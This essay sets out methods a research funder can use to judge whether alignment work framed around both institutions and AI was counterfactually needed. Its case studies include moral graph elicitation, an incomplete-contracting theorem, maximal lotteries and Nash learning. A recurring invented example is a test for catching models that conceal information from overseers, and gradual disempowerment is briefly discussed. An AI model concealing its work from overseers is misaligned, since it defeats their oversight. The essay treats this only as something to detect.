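Evaluators have two methods for this. Contribution analysis suits programmes that are one influence among many and have no control group. The evaluator writes down, step by step, how the programme should lead to the outcome, along with the assumptions behind each step. She checks the evidence for each step, considers what else could have produced the outcome, and gathers more evidence where the account is weakest. She then judges whether the programme was among the causes, much as she would with the NESS test. Process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events such as the outbreak of a war, tests rival explanations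 more strictly. The investigator writes out each explanation and looks for evidence that she would expect if one were true but that would surprise her if another were.

### Two paths to the same result

Suppose the group behind the invented concealment test says it got the idea from tax inspectors, who catch firms by comparing the accounts a firm shows them with the accounts it shows investors. A sceptic thinks ordinary AI research would have led the same people to the same place. The funder writes out both paths:

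| Step | Claimed path | AI-only path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inspectors compare two sets of accounts from one firm | Researchers catch errors by asking a model the same question in different words |
| Idea | A model that conceals something may tell different overseers different things | A model that conceals something may contradict itself when the wording changes |
| Design | The model reports the same work to two overseers with different interests | The team varies the questioner as well as the wording |
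| Result | The concealment test | The same test |

Both paths end in the same test, so the test's success is not evidence for either path. The funder has to look at the steps that led to it. On the claimed path, she needs to know whether anyone made the comparison with tax before the design existed. On the AI-only path, the doubtful step is the move from varying the wording to varying the questioner. If an outside engineer says that any competent team would have tried that within a month, the framing saved little time.

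It is best to have a sceptic write the AI-only path, because a group tends to write a weak version of its rival's path.

### The four tests

Process tracers sort evidence by how likely it is to turn up if the claim is true, and how likely if the claim is false. That gives four standard tests, which here would look like this:

- A straw in the wind is only slightly more likely if the claim is true. The group's paper might open with two pages on tax inspectors. That counts a little in favour of the framing, but people often write introductions last, with reviewers in mind.
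- A hoop test looks for evidence that a true claim could hardly fail to leave. The group must have been thinking about tax inspection before it wrote the first working version. If the code came first, the claim is all but dead. Passing proves little, because a group that studies regulators will nearly always have read about them first.
- A smoking gun is hard to explain unless the claim is true, though its absence means little. An engineer who gave up on the problem in March might write to a friend in May that a chapter on tax audits had given her the missing step. Few people write such messages, even when they would be true.
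- Doubly decisive evidence almost has to exist if the claim is true and almost never exists if it is false. Suppose the group logged a full year of AI-only attempts before anyone mentioned tax. If the framing was necessary, the log should show those attempts stuck at one point and the tax idea getting past it. If it wasn't, at least one attempt should have been closing in on the test. Hardly any group keeps such a log.

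It is easy to apply these tests to the wrong claim, because a note may prove that the engineer used the tax idea without showing whether she needed it to find the test. The message in May is strong evidence that she needed it, because she had already given up in March. Had she not given up, the message would show only where the idea came from.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule turns such evidence into a probability. Suppose a funder starts with a 30% probability that the framing was necessary for the group. She should write this number down before she sees any records. She finds a notebook entry, dated two weeks before the first design, that compares models with tax-dodging firms. If the framing was necessary, she thinks the chance of finding such an entry was only 0.6, since notebooks have gaps. If it wasn't, she puts the chance at 0.2, since people who often think about regulators might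 have made the comparison anyway.

0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18

0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56

Her probability rises from 30% to 56%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the framing was necessary than if it was not, is 0.6/0.2, or 3. The 0.2 is the estimate most open to dispute. If she decides that a group like this had a 0.4 chance of writing the entry even if the framing was unnecessary, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her probability rises only to 39%.

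The four tests differ in how far they can move her from 30%, and in which direction. With invented chances for each:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if necessary | Chance if not | Probability if she finds it | Probability if she looks and doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |

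A funder can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each would take her from 30% to 79%. But if the second piece is an interview in which the writer of the notebook entry retells it, she learns almost nothing new and should stay near the 56% she reached from the entry alone.

### Which records to ask for

Most of the evidence is in files that the group controls. A funder should ask for all the files from a set period, because a group that picks its own excerpts will pick the flattering ones, perhaps without meaning to.

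Dated drafts show the order in which ideas arrived. The research plan of the Full Stack Alignment Task Force has no date, and the group describes it as a document it still maintains, so comparing it with the published paper does not establish which came first. The plan covers much the same five problem areas as the paper, but its abstract refers to explicit modelling of norms and values where the paper's abstract has "thick models of value". If the plan came first, the group had settled on its problems before it had a name for its solution.

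Notebooks record failed attempts, which published papers usually leave out. Code history is harder to tidy up afterwards, and it shows what the first version did and whose code it copied. If the first version of the concealment test was a modified consistency checker, it looks much more plausible that AI research alone could have led to the result. Exchanges with reviewers can show that a referee asked for the passage on institutions after the work was finished.

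Grant text is useful because the group wrote it before knowing the result, but the group also wrote it for a particular reader. A funder can allow for this by comparing applications for the same project to different funders. If the tax inspectors appear only in the application to a foundation that cares about corporate regulation, they probably mattered less to the research.

People who have left the group are worth interviewing because they no longer depend on its agenda succeeding, though some will have grudges. Asking them what the team was stuck on in a given month is better than asking whether the framing mattered. The interviewer should speak to each of them separately, before showing them any documents.

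All interviews suffer from self-serving recollection. A researcher who has built her reputation on the joint framing has told the story of its success many times, and she may have dropped a dead end or a lucky accident with each telling. She can be honest and still remember the work as more direct than it was. Her colleagues have heard the story and may repeat it as their own memory. Researchers who study only AI have the opposite temptation, to remember the idea as obvious. When a document from the time conflicts with a later memory, the document should normally take precedence.

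### The deletion check

The deletion check needs only the finished work. The funder, or an expert she hires, rewrites the proof or method without its institutional vocabulary and sees what is lost. In the concealment test, replacing "firm" with "model" and "inspector" with "overseer" leaves instructions that make sense, and the test still catches as many concealments, so the method doesn't depend on any fact about firms.

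Even if the result survives being rewritten without the institutional framing, that framing may have suggested the method. The rewriting tests what the result depends on, not how it was found, and people often reach an idea by a route they later don't need. Losing part of the argument isn't conclusive either. If the rewriting removes a theorem about auditing that the proof relies on, the result needed the theorem, but perhaps only as a tool borrowed from another field.

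Sometimes it is clear what an argument loses when one half of the study is removed. In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) suggest that societies may do better to regulate corporations by broad principles than by precise rules. They note that deep learning succeeded where AI built on hand-written rules had struggled, and that reproducing a deep network would take an enormous number of explicit rules. They add that anything maximising a reward within fixed limits tends to end up right against those limits, as a profit-maximising firm ends up at the edge of the law. They argue that the lesson should carry over because corporations resemble learning machines. Without the corporations, only a familiar point about deep learning remains. The argument needs the analogy, but the recommendation may not, since lawyers have long debated precise rules and broad standards and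 could favour standards for reasons unrelated to deep learning.

### Moral graph elicitation

Moral graph elicitation turns many people's values into something developers can train a language model on. Its creators now promote the joint framing, and they left enough of a public record to trace how they developed the method. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a trial with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

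Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, another a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the third the weapons used by the January 6th rioters. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. It then asked what the participant pays attention to when making such choices, and wrote the answer up as a "values card". One participant who began by calling abortion murder ended with a card about helping believers keep to their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

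GPT-4 then wrote short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The two values were linked in the graph if most participants agreed. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a web page ranking algorithm that lets votes build on each other along a chain of links.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. The researchers also ran two comparison groups of 300 people on pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. Anthropic had used the site to collect principles for a model. Participants in the moral graph trial gave higher ratings on every question about legitimacy that the researchers reported. These ratings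 cover only the process, and Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested a model trained on the graph. They also concede that GPT-4's stories may have swayed people.

As a named programme, full-stack alignment fails the hoop test for this result because it did not exist when the trial took place. The Meaning Alignment Institute introduced the method in August 2023, and its *OpenAI x DFT* reported the trial that October. The institute announced full-stack alignment in July 2025, 21 months after that report. Edelman and colleagues then presented the earlier work as an example of their approach.

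One could object that the researchers held the joint view before they had a name for it, and there is decent evidence that they held something like it. Edelman began an early proposal for the method by asking readers to imagine being Instagram's recommender system. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal written while the team was working on its paper, Klingefjord warned that AI aligned with its operator's intent is aligned with society's existing incentives. The proposal also gives his background as AI Objectives, one of the groups that Shallow Review places alongside full-stack alignment. The 2024 paper describes a campaign model that faithfully helps one party win votes and, under competitive pressure, damages public debate.

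One can worry about what bad institutions will do with obedient AI without assuming that institutions and AI share a structure. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues proposed changing the models, partly because laws change too slowly, and they called this complementary to legislation. They also gave a complete argument about AI alone, which a reader can follow without any opinion about markets or states. They listed six criteria for a training target for values, such as being fine-grained and hard to manipulate, argued that existing training methods fall short on at least one, and built an alternative meant to do better.

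The deletion check gives a similar answer. The values cards draw on philosophers who wrote about choice, chiefly Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and the interviews, stories and graph all remain after the rewriting. The material on politics disappears. The researchers took their account of legitimacy from political theory, based the voting on stories partly on deliberative democracy, and modelled the shared graph on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. The work does owe these ideas to the study of institutions, but it seems to have borrowed them as tools. OpenAI paid for the trial through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and any team in such a programme would have had reason to read about democracy.

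On this evidence, the wider concern about institutions probably motivated the work, but there is little sign that the method depended on studying institutions and AI together. The sentence in the grant proposal is only weak evidence that it did, because anyone raising money for research on values might have written it. Earlier notes would be nearly conclusive evidence if they showed that Edelman first sketched values cards as a way to redesign companies or public services, and only later applied them to language models.

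### From incomplete contracts to a theorem

The other case began with economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, compared contracts with the objectives that developers give AI systems. Contracts nearly always leave something out, because nobody foresees everything, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions, which score how good each outcome is, leave things out for similar reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should expect these gaps and plan for them, as economists do with contracts.

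One of their lessons came from economists' work on employees with several tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. The school may do better to pay a flat salary. Likewise, if the developers of a self-driving car can reward cooperation with other drivers only crudely, they may have to weaken the car's reward for speed.

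"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" makes its most important claim about institutions. A worker paid for each box she moves will still walk around a vase in her way, because courts, her reputation and her own sense of shame fill the gap in her contract. A robot given the same terms will knock the vase over. The paper therefore argues that AI systems must learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to count that against an action.

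Three years later, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a human cares about L features of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J < L of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that a feature missing from the objective can fall far enough. Then a robot that keeps optimising any fixed incomplete objective will eventually push the human's welfare below any given level.

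The main argument of the proof is short. It starts with the state that scores best on the robot's objective among those the human would still accept. The robot can raise that score by slightly reducing a feature that the objective omits and using the freed resources to increase one that it includes. So the robot's best state must be one that the human would not accept.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose value is the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The four squares can sum to at most 100. If all four features start at 5, the total is 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement will raise each to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14. They also show that a human who keeps updating the objective can do better, if the system wastes nothing and changes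 the world slowly enough for her to react.

The claim that this theorem grew out of work on contracts is plausible. The two papers share an author, and the later one credits the earlier under related work and calls its own model an incomplete principal-agent problem. Updating the objective also resembles renegotiating a contract, a parallel that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already drawn.

There is almost nothing to remove in the deletion check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell switch to "human" and "robot" when they define the model. Their proofs use continuity, limits and trade-offs, and don't involve courts, bargaining or employees with their own aims. They do not cite the 1991 paper by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom on employees with several tasks, although it may be the closest counterpart to the theorem in economics and the 2018 paper discusses it. This omission is weak evidence against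 a direct adaptation.

A short path to the result also runs through AI research alone. In 2016, AI researchers described "negative side effects", which arise when a designer leaves out something that matters. That same year, Hadfield-Menell and others published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals. Both came before the contracting paper, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite them. Someone who knew this work could well have asked when an omission becomes harmful.

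A tool borrowed from contract theory was probably enough, and the theorem may not have needed even that. Contract theory may have suggested the question, or made it seem worth asking sooner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew lessons for AI researchers but offered little to contract lawyers. They also stressed that human agents have their own goals, while an AI system in principle shares its designer's. The theorem doesn't use the part of their paper closest to the joint framing, which covers courts and social norms.

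Later citations are poor evidence of how anyone came to the idea, because they mostly show how later writers classify the literature. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the theorem as a formal treatment of the principal-agent problem, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the 2018 paper for the link between reward design and that problem. A funder who worked backwards from these citations might instead conclude that the theorem came out of economics. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the implications of incomplete contracting for aligning language models "underexplored", seven years after the proposal. Perhaps few AI researchers would have come to the idea by themselves, or perhaps those who knew of it found little use for it.

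### What other people would have done

Even a complete record covers only the people who kept it. Hadfield-Menell's notebooks might prove that he took the question from contract theory, but they couldn't show whether someone working on side effects would have proved the same theorem a year later. The Meaning Alignment Institute's files also can't show what another team would have built with OpenAI's money.

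The probability that the field needed the framing can be much lower than the probability that one group did. In the worked update, the funder reached 56% for the group with the concealment test. If the ten independent AI-only teams from the earlier example are also at work, the probability for the field is about 6%.

Evidence against the framing generalizes more easily from the group to the field. If the group's code history contains a working concealment test from before anyone had thought about tax inspectors, AI-only research could produce the test, because the group had already produced it that way.

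## Comparing the result with parallel AI-only work

The best evidence that AI-only research would have reached a result is an independent parallel, a case where an AI-only team reached it without drawing on the joint work. One good parallel can refute the claim that the field needed the joint framing, even if the joint group's notebooks show that the group itself needed it.

### How to search

Suppose the funder is still examining the invented concealment test. She first restates it in neutral terms, as a procedure that detects when a model withholds information by comparing the reports it gives to two questioners with different interests. She leaves out the tax inspectors because including them in the search would mostly turn up people who already think about institutions. She also writes a looser version, covering any procedure that catches as many concealments with similar resources. Then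 she lists other names AI researchers might use, such as consistency checking or cross-examination.

Her search of AI-only work should start from the year when someone could first have posed the problem and continue past publication for about the length of a project, because rivals who had nearly finished will still publish. She follows citations from the closest matches and asks a few specialists what the neutral description reminds them of, without telling them where it came from. She lists the terms and databases she tried, because finding nothing means little unless readers can see where she looked.

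Each match then needs a date, and the choice of date can change who came first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, give an example from structural biology. Teams in Leiden and at the University of California, Irvine, worked out the three-dimensional structure of the same protein complex. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure to the field's shared database on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and it became public in June, two months before Leiden's. The database hides uploads until publication, so each team had finished before it could see the other's structure there. For AI work, the funder can record when the idea first appears in a draft, when the code first worked and when the first version became public.

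She checks independence by looking for citations, shared authors, shared employers, acknowledgements and talks that both teams attended. A citation is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that one team depended on the other, because authors who learn of a rival during revision rightly add a reference. In Hill and Stein's data, a third of the beaten teams cite the winner, although all of them had uploaded their own structures before the winner's became public. The share is below 14% for pairs released less than a month apart and 64% when the gap exceeds eight months.

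Supporters and sceptics of the framing will disagree about whether two results are the same, so the funder should have coders who don't know the source of each result decide. Someone else first summarises each result in half a page, using the same format and leaving out names, dates and any vocabulary that would reveal the source. Two coders then mark each pair as the same or different. The set should include some pairs that everyone agrees are the same and some that only share a topic, to test whether the coders can tell them apart.

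Raw agreement between coders can overstate their reliability because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 32 of 40 pairs, or 80%, and each marks three quarters of the pairs as different. By chance alone they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. They therefore achieved (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 47%, of the possible agreement beyond chance. This figure is called Cohen's kappa, and 47% is low enough that the funder should rewrite the descriptions and try again.

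Other people should decide whether each match counts as AI-only. They need to see the vocabulary that the first coders must not see.

### One rule under four names

A search of this kind works well on a method for training models when people disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with the usual method in a small example. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two others rank red first, green second and blue last. Standard RLHF in effect combines these preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A fully trained model would therefore answer "red", although three of the five people rank blue first.

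Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with most people preferring red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. No colour then beats both of the others, and standard training will end up favouring one of them more or less by accident.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has an older rule for such cases. A maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, picks an answer at random using carefully chosen probabilities. Write M(a,b) for the number of people who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

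the sum over all a and b of p(a) × M(a,b) × q(b) ≥ 0

So no other lottery beats it on average. In the five-person example, blue gets all the probability. In a circle with equal majorities, each colour gets a third.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, reached the same solution through game theory. They set up a contest between two models, π and π′, in which each tries to give the answer that people prefer, and look for the model that does best against its strongest opponent:

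maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The argument in the paper's main text relies on game theory and learning theory and does not use voting rules.

The two definitions match because one measure is a rescaling of the other. If n people all have strict preferences, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b is 1/2 + M(a,b)/(2n), so whatever has the best worst case on one measure also has it on the other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning and its variants imitate maximal lotteries, so coders can rely on a theorem for most of their work here. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the conditions for an exact match: a fixed prompt, a finite set of possible answers, and no penalty for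 moving away from the original model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm includes such a penalty, so a model trained with it will only come close to the maximal lottery.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed the same solution in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* a month after Munos and colleagues, but they started from voting theory. They call it the minimax winner and credit Kreweras and Fishburn, among others. Both teams illustrate it with preferences that run in a circle among three options, where the solution gives each option a third of the probability. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, while Swamy and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks, using an algorithm in which a single model plays against itself. A coder should record that the two papers reached the same solution with different algorithms.

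The two papers may not have reached the idea independently. The conference version of Swamy and colleagues' paper cites Munos and colleagues. Swamy did most of his work on the paper as a student researcher at Google Research, and nearly all of Munos's team worked at Google DeepMind, so the idea could have passed between them in conversation. But the papers appeared only a month apart, which is a short time to invent an algorithm, prove that it converges and test it. The first public version of Swamy and colleagues' paper and any earlier drafts would show whether they already had the method in December 2023.

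Swamy and colleagues also note that a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and others calls the same solution a von Neumann winner. That paper was about learning from paired comparisons, years before anyone trained chatbots that way. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also traces Nash learning to a 2015 paper, and from there to Fishburn. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and others were the first to consider the approach for human feedback, before Munos and colleagues, who cite them. The rule had at least four names, so a funder who searched only for "maximal lottery" would have missed most of its history in AI. The question of independence also applies to the 2015 work. If Dudík and his co-authors took the idea from voting theory, both later routes have a common source.

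If a joint group had claimed in 2025 that only the study of voting institutions could have led to this solution, it would have been wrong, because AI researchers had reached the solution through game theory and published it more than a year earlier. Even the papers that use voting theory don't depend on studying institutions and AI together. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a strong formal comparison by treating a language model as a kind of voting rule, but they borrow voting theory as a tool for improving the model.

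Voting theory did contribute decades of theorems about maximal lotteries, which game theory alone had not supplied. Maximal lotteries always choose the option that beats every other one head to head, if such an option exists, and adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the outcome. They are also the only random voting rule that satisfies a version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no ordinary rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. AI researchers would otherwise have had to prove all of this again or do without it. Voting theory probably didn't help them find the solution any sooner, but it may have saved them years of work on proving its guarantees.

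Here too, later papers are unreliable evidence of where the idea came from. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the maximal lottery "the foundation" for Nash learning, a mathematically fair description that is misleading about how Nash learning originated.

### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

The other case is an argument about society, which is much harder to code than a formula. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI gradually takes over that work, people could lose their influence even if no AI system turns against them. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes an overlapping argument that starts from the resource curse, economists' name for the bad government often found in countries that depend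 on oil or minerals. A government with oil money relies less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to invest in them. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do people's jobs to weaken the incentives of governments and companies in the same way.

| Date | Conflicting preferences in training | People losing influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 and 1984 | Kreweras and Fishburn describe maximal lotteries | |
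| 2015 | Dudík and others use the von Neumann winner | |
| December 2023 | Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning | |
| January 2024 | Swamy and colleagues propose the minimax winner | |
| January 2025 | Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the link to maximal lotteries | Drago publishes a first essay on the intelligence curse, and Kulveit and colleagues publish their paper a few weeks later |
| April 2025 | | Drago and Laine publish a longer version |

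The dates suggest that the January essay and the paper arose separately, unless drafts circulated. Anything that appears only in the April version could have been influenced by the paper. Stated in neutral terms, both works claim that institutions which no longer need people's labour lose a reason to look after them. Coders would probably judge this core claim to be the same in both. They might well disagree about the rest, because Kulveit and colleagues also discuss culture and how failures in one part of society spread to another.

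It is harder to decide whether either work is AI-only. Kulveit's group is part of the small field that uses the joint framing, and its paper treats economies and states as systems that can be more or less aligned with people. *The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about how governments and companies behave, so it isn't AI-only either. But it treats AI as a shock to institutions, much like an oil discovery, and takes its main tool from economics. Its argument doesn't require AI and institutions to share a structure.

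A coder who must label *The Intelligence Curse* "joint" or "AI-only" will be wrong either way. It would be better to ask her three separate questions: whether the work studies only AI systems, whether its argument assumes a shared structure, and whether its authors drew on joint work. The answers are roughly no, no, and, for the April version, perhaps.

How much the parallel matters depends on which counterfactual the funder is considering. If she is deciding about one grant to Kulveit's group, Drago and Laine's essay reduces the credit due to the grant, even though it isn't AI-only, because they would have been writing anyway. If she wants to know whether AI-only research would have produced the argument, the essay provides almost no evidence. Both works came from people looking at institutions, so this case offers some support for studying institutions, but little for the stronger claim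 that institutions and AI share a structure.

### How often researchers find the same thing

To judge how surprising it is when a careful search finds no parallel, the funder needs to know how often independent discovery normally happens. Lists of famous cases, such as the nearly 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922, don't help much because nobody has a matching list of the ideas that only one person had. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, in New Things Under the Sun, collects several attempts at a proper count.

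In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that someone else had published a result of theirs first at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project, but that figure is more useful for estimating a rate. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%.

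Hill and Stein had better data, because the protein database records finished work before anyone publishes it. They examined 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017 and counted two as a race if the proteins' building blocks matched closely enough and the second team uploaded its structure before the first team's became public. Just under 5% of the structures were in a race, and a finished structure had a 2.9% chance of losing one. Clancy, working from an earlier version, gives the 2.9% as the share of proteins found more than once. In a subsample of races that involved a top journal, the chance of losing was 8.1%. Structural biologists who imagined having just finished a very promising project put the chance at 27%, so a funder shouldn't rely on researchers' sense of how close their rivals are.

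Painter and colleagues' study comes closest to the joint framing because it mostly measures how often people borrow the same concept from another field. They looked for technical words that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use in later papers. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, and Clancy thinks the true figure is nearer 2% or 3%.

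Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side. His algorithm found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The ratio of pairs to papers, less than 0.04%, isn't a usable rate because the method requires both papers to have at least five citations and needs the full text of at least three papers that cite them together. It also misses cases where the scientists who lost the race gave up or were forgotten.

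### From a yearly rate to a long wait

These studies count discoveries made at nearly the same time, whereas a funder wants to know whether anyone would have found the result eventually. Clancy estimates this by assuming that the chance r of other researchers publishing an idea is the same every year. The chance that none of them publishes it within T years is then (1 − r)^T. Over 20 years, that is 54% if r is 3%, and 12% if r is 10%.

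This r is the rediscovery rate, provided the funder counts only AI-only researchers. The table adds an invented rate of 30% for a problem that many people are working on:

| Rediscovery rate | Nobody finds it in 5 years | Nobody finds it in 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 10 years |
| 30% | 17% | under 0.1% | 3.3 years |

Clancy thinks his estimate for ordinary papers is rather high. If a project takes two years instead of one, a 2% to 3% risk per project leaves a 74% to 82% chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years. He also doubts that the rate stays constant, since progress in neighbouring areas can make a missed idea easier or harder to see.

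The bigger problem is that an average hides large differences between results. Suppose half of all results have a rediscovery rate of 1% a year and the other half 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that nobody finds a randomly chosen result in 20 years is 42%, compared with 12% in the table. The average wait is more than 50 years instead of 10. A funder therefore has to consider what kind of result she has before she picks a rate.

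An idea's likely importance is the best guide to whether others are pursuing it, because researchers compete for results they expect to matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would bring, using only what scientists could know beforehand, and found that promising proteins attracted many more teams. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures that teams raced to solve received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

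Clancy concludes that the main course of science is fairly robust, but that its finer details could easily have turned out differently. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, since few people look for them. This suggests that a joint agenda could earn the most credit for finding ideas of this kind. Plenty of AI-only teams will look for a better way to measure honesty in models, because its value is obvious. But if studying regulators made the group notice a problem that AI researchers had no reason to think about, the rediscovery rate might be very low.

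None of the measured rates transfers well to AI. A protein has one right structure, which is why Hill and Stein chose to study proteins. They contrast this with economics, where two papers on the same question may use such different methods that neither makes the other redundant. Much alignment research is more like economics. Publication habits also differ. In structural biology, 80% of those surveyed rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them, so two teams can work on the same protein for years without knowing it. AI researchers often post drafts as soon as they finish, so their rivals hear about a result sooner and can drop their own projects before leaving any trace. And companies may never publish what they find.

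For these reasons, visible duplication in AI is a poor guide to the true rate. The field has also grown so fast that a rate from five years ago may be out of date, and AI research agents could raise it further. For a well-known alignment problem, 3% a year is probably far too low. The funder can get a better estimate by running the same search on about 50 AI-only results of a similar kind and age. If the search finds parallels for 20 of them but none for the joint result, that is some evidence that the joint result has no parallel. If it finds parallels for only one or two, the search may be bad at finding them.

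### When the result is already public

Once the joint group publishes, the people best placed to find the result independently are also the most likely to read about it. They then stop looking, because a second discovery earns little credit. The lack of a parallel AI-only result after publication is therefore almost no evidence that the result needed a joint study.

Teams that continue after a rival publishes first may change direction. Hill and Stein studied teams that had collected their data but had not yet uploaded a protein structure when a competitor's appeared. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams beaten at the last moment, and they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. In AI, a team that had half built a concealment test might turn it into a paper about which models conceal most, and someone searching for parallel work would no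 longer recognise it as a parallel.

The years before publication are more informative than the months after it. Suppose the funder is comparing an annual rediscovery rate of 30% with one of 3%. For about six months after publication, rivals who were already at work may still publish what they had planned. The chance that none of them publishes the result in that time is 84% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one, so its absence favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The chance that five years would pass without the result before the group published is 17% at the higher rate and 86% at the lower, a ratio of about 5. But she can count only years in which the problem was known and people had the means to solve it. If the result is a test for deliberate concealment, for example, she can't count the years before models were capable of it.

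War and politics have occasionally kept news of discoveries from spreading, which gives a rare look at what people find when they can't read each other's work. Clancy describes how the First World War split science into two camps. The share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the camps' research topics drifted further apart each year of the war. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might have helped. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

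Two capable communities can miss each other's results for decades, which helps the case for funding people with unusual starting points. But the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious effect on how many papers American mathematicians wrote or how often others cited them. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had already reached the United States, or Americans had found them too.

### Discoveries nobody else was near

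Some results may have no parallel because nobody else was close. In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks people who want their work to matter should study such discoveries, because a researcher who would soon have been replaced has changed little. He considers lists of multiple discoveries useful for learning which parts of history were bound to happen. To find discoveries without parallels, he looks for a long gap between a discovery and its nearest forerunner, with no real progress in between. His leading example is Claude Shannon's information theory, since the closest earlier work he knows of was 20 years older and lacked the core ideas. He also suggests special relativity, penicillin and the germ theory of disease, and invites readers to dispute them.

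One reply to Wentworth's post objects that it is hard to verify that a discovery was singular. The quick acceptance of Shannon's and Einstein's ideas suggests that their fields may have been ready for them, and competitors close behind may never have had a chance to publish. Einstein later wrote that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905. Several people in the early twentieth century had ideas similar to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, though it looks like the work of one man far ahead of his time.

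The clearest evidence of how long a result would have taken to appear without its discoverer comes from discoveries that people ignored, because others then had time to find them again. Gregor Mendel published his rules of heredity in 1866, and Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* recounts how Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns rediscovered them three decades later. That shows how far ahead Mendel was, but his work made little difference in the meantime, and the rediscoverers would have supplied the rules without him. A result that people take up at once can have far more influence, but then we can't observe how long others would have taken to find it.

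The same reply lists evidence that might persuade a sceptic. Everyone in a small field might say they weren't close, though they could be too generous, and they can't know what their students would have found the next year. Mathematicians might immediately celebrate a lost proof found in an antique shop. Or a very large donation might revive a field that had languished for decades, although the revival would then be due to the money rather than to any way of framing the problem. The reply adds that a discovery needn't be singular to be valuable. If important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward too.

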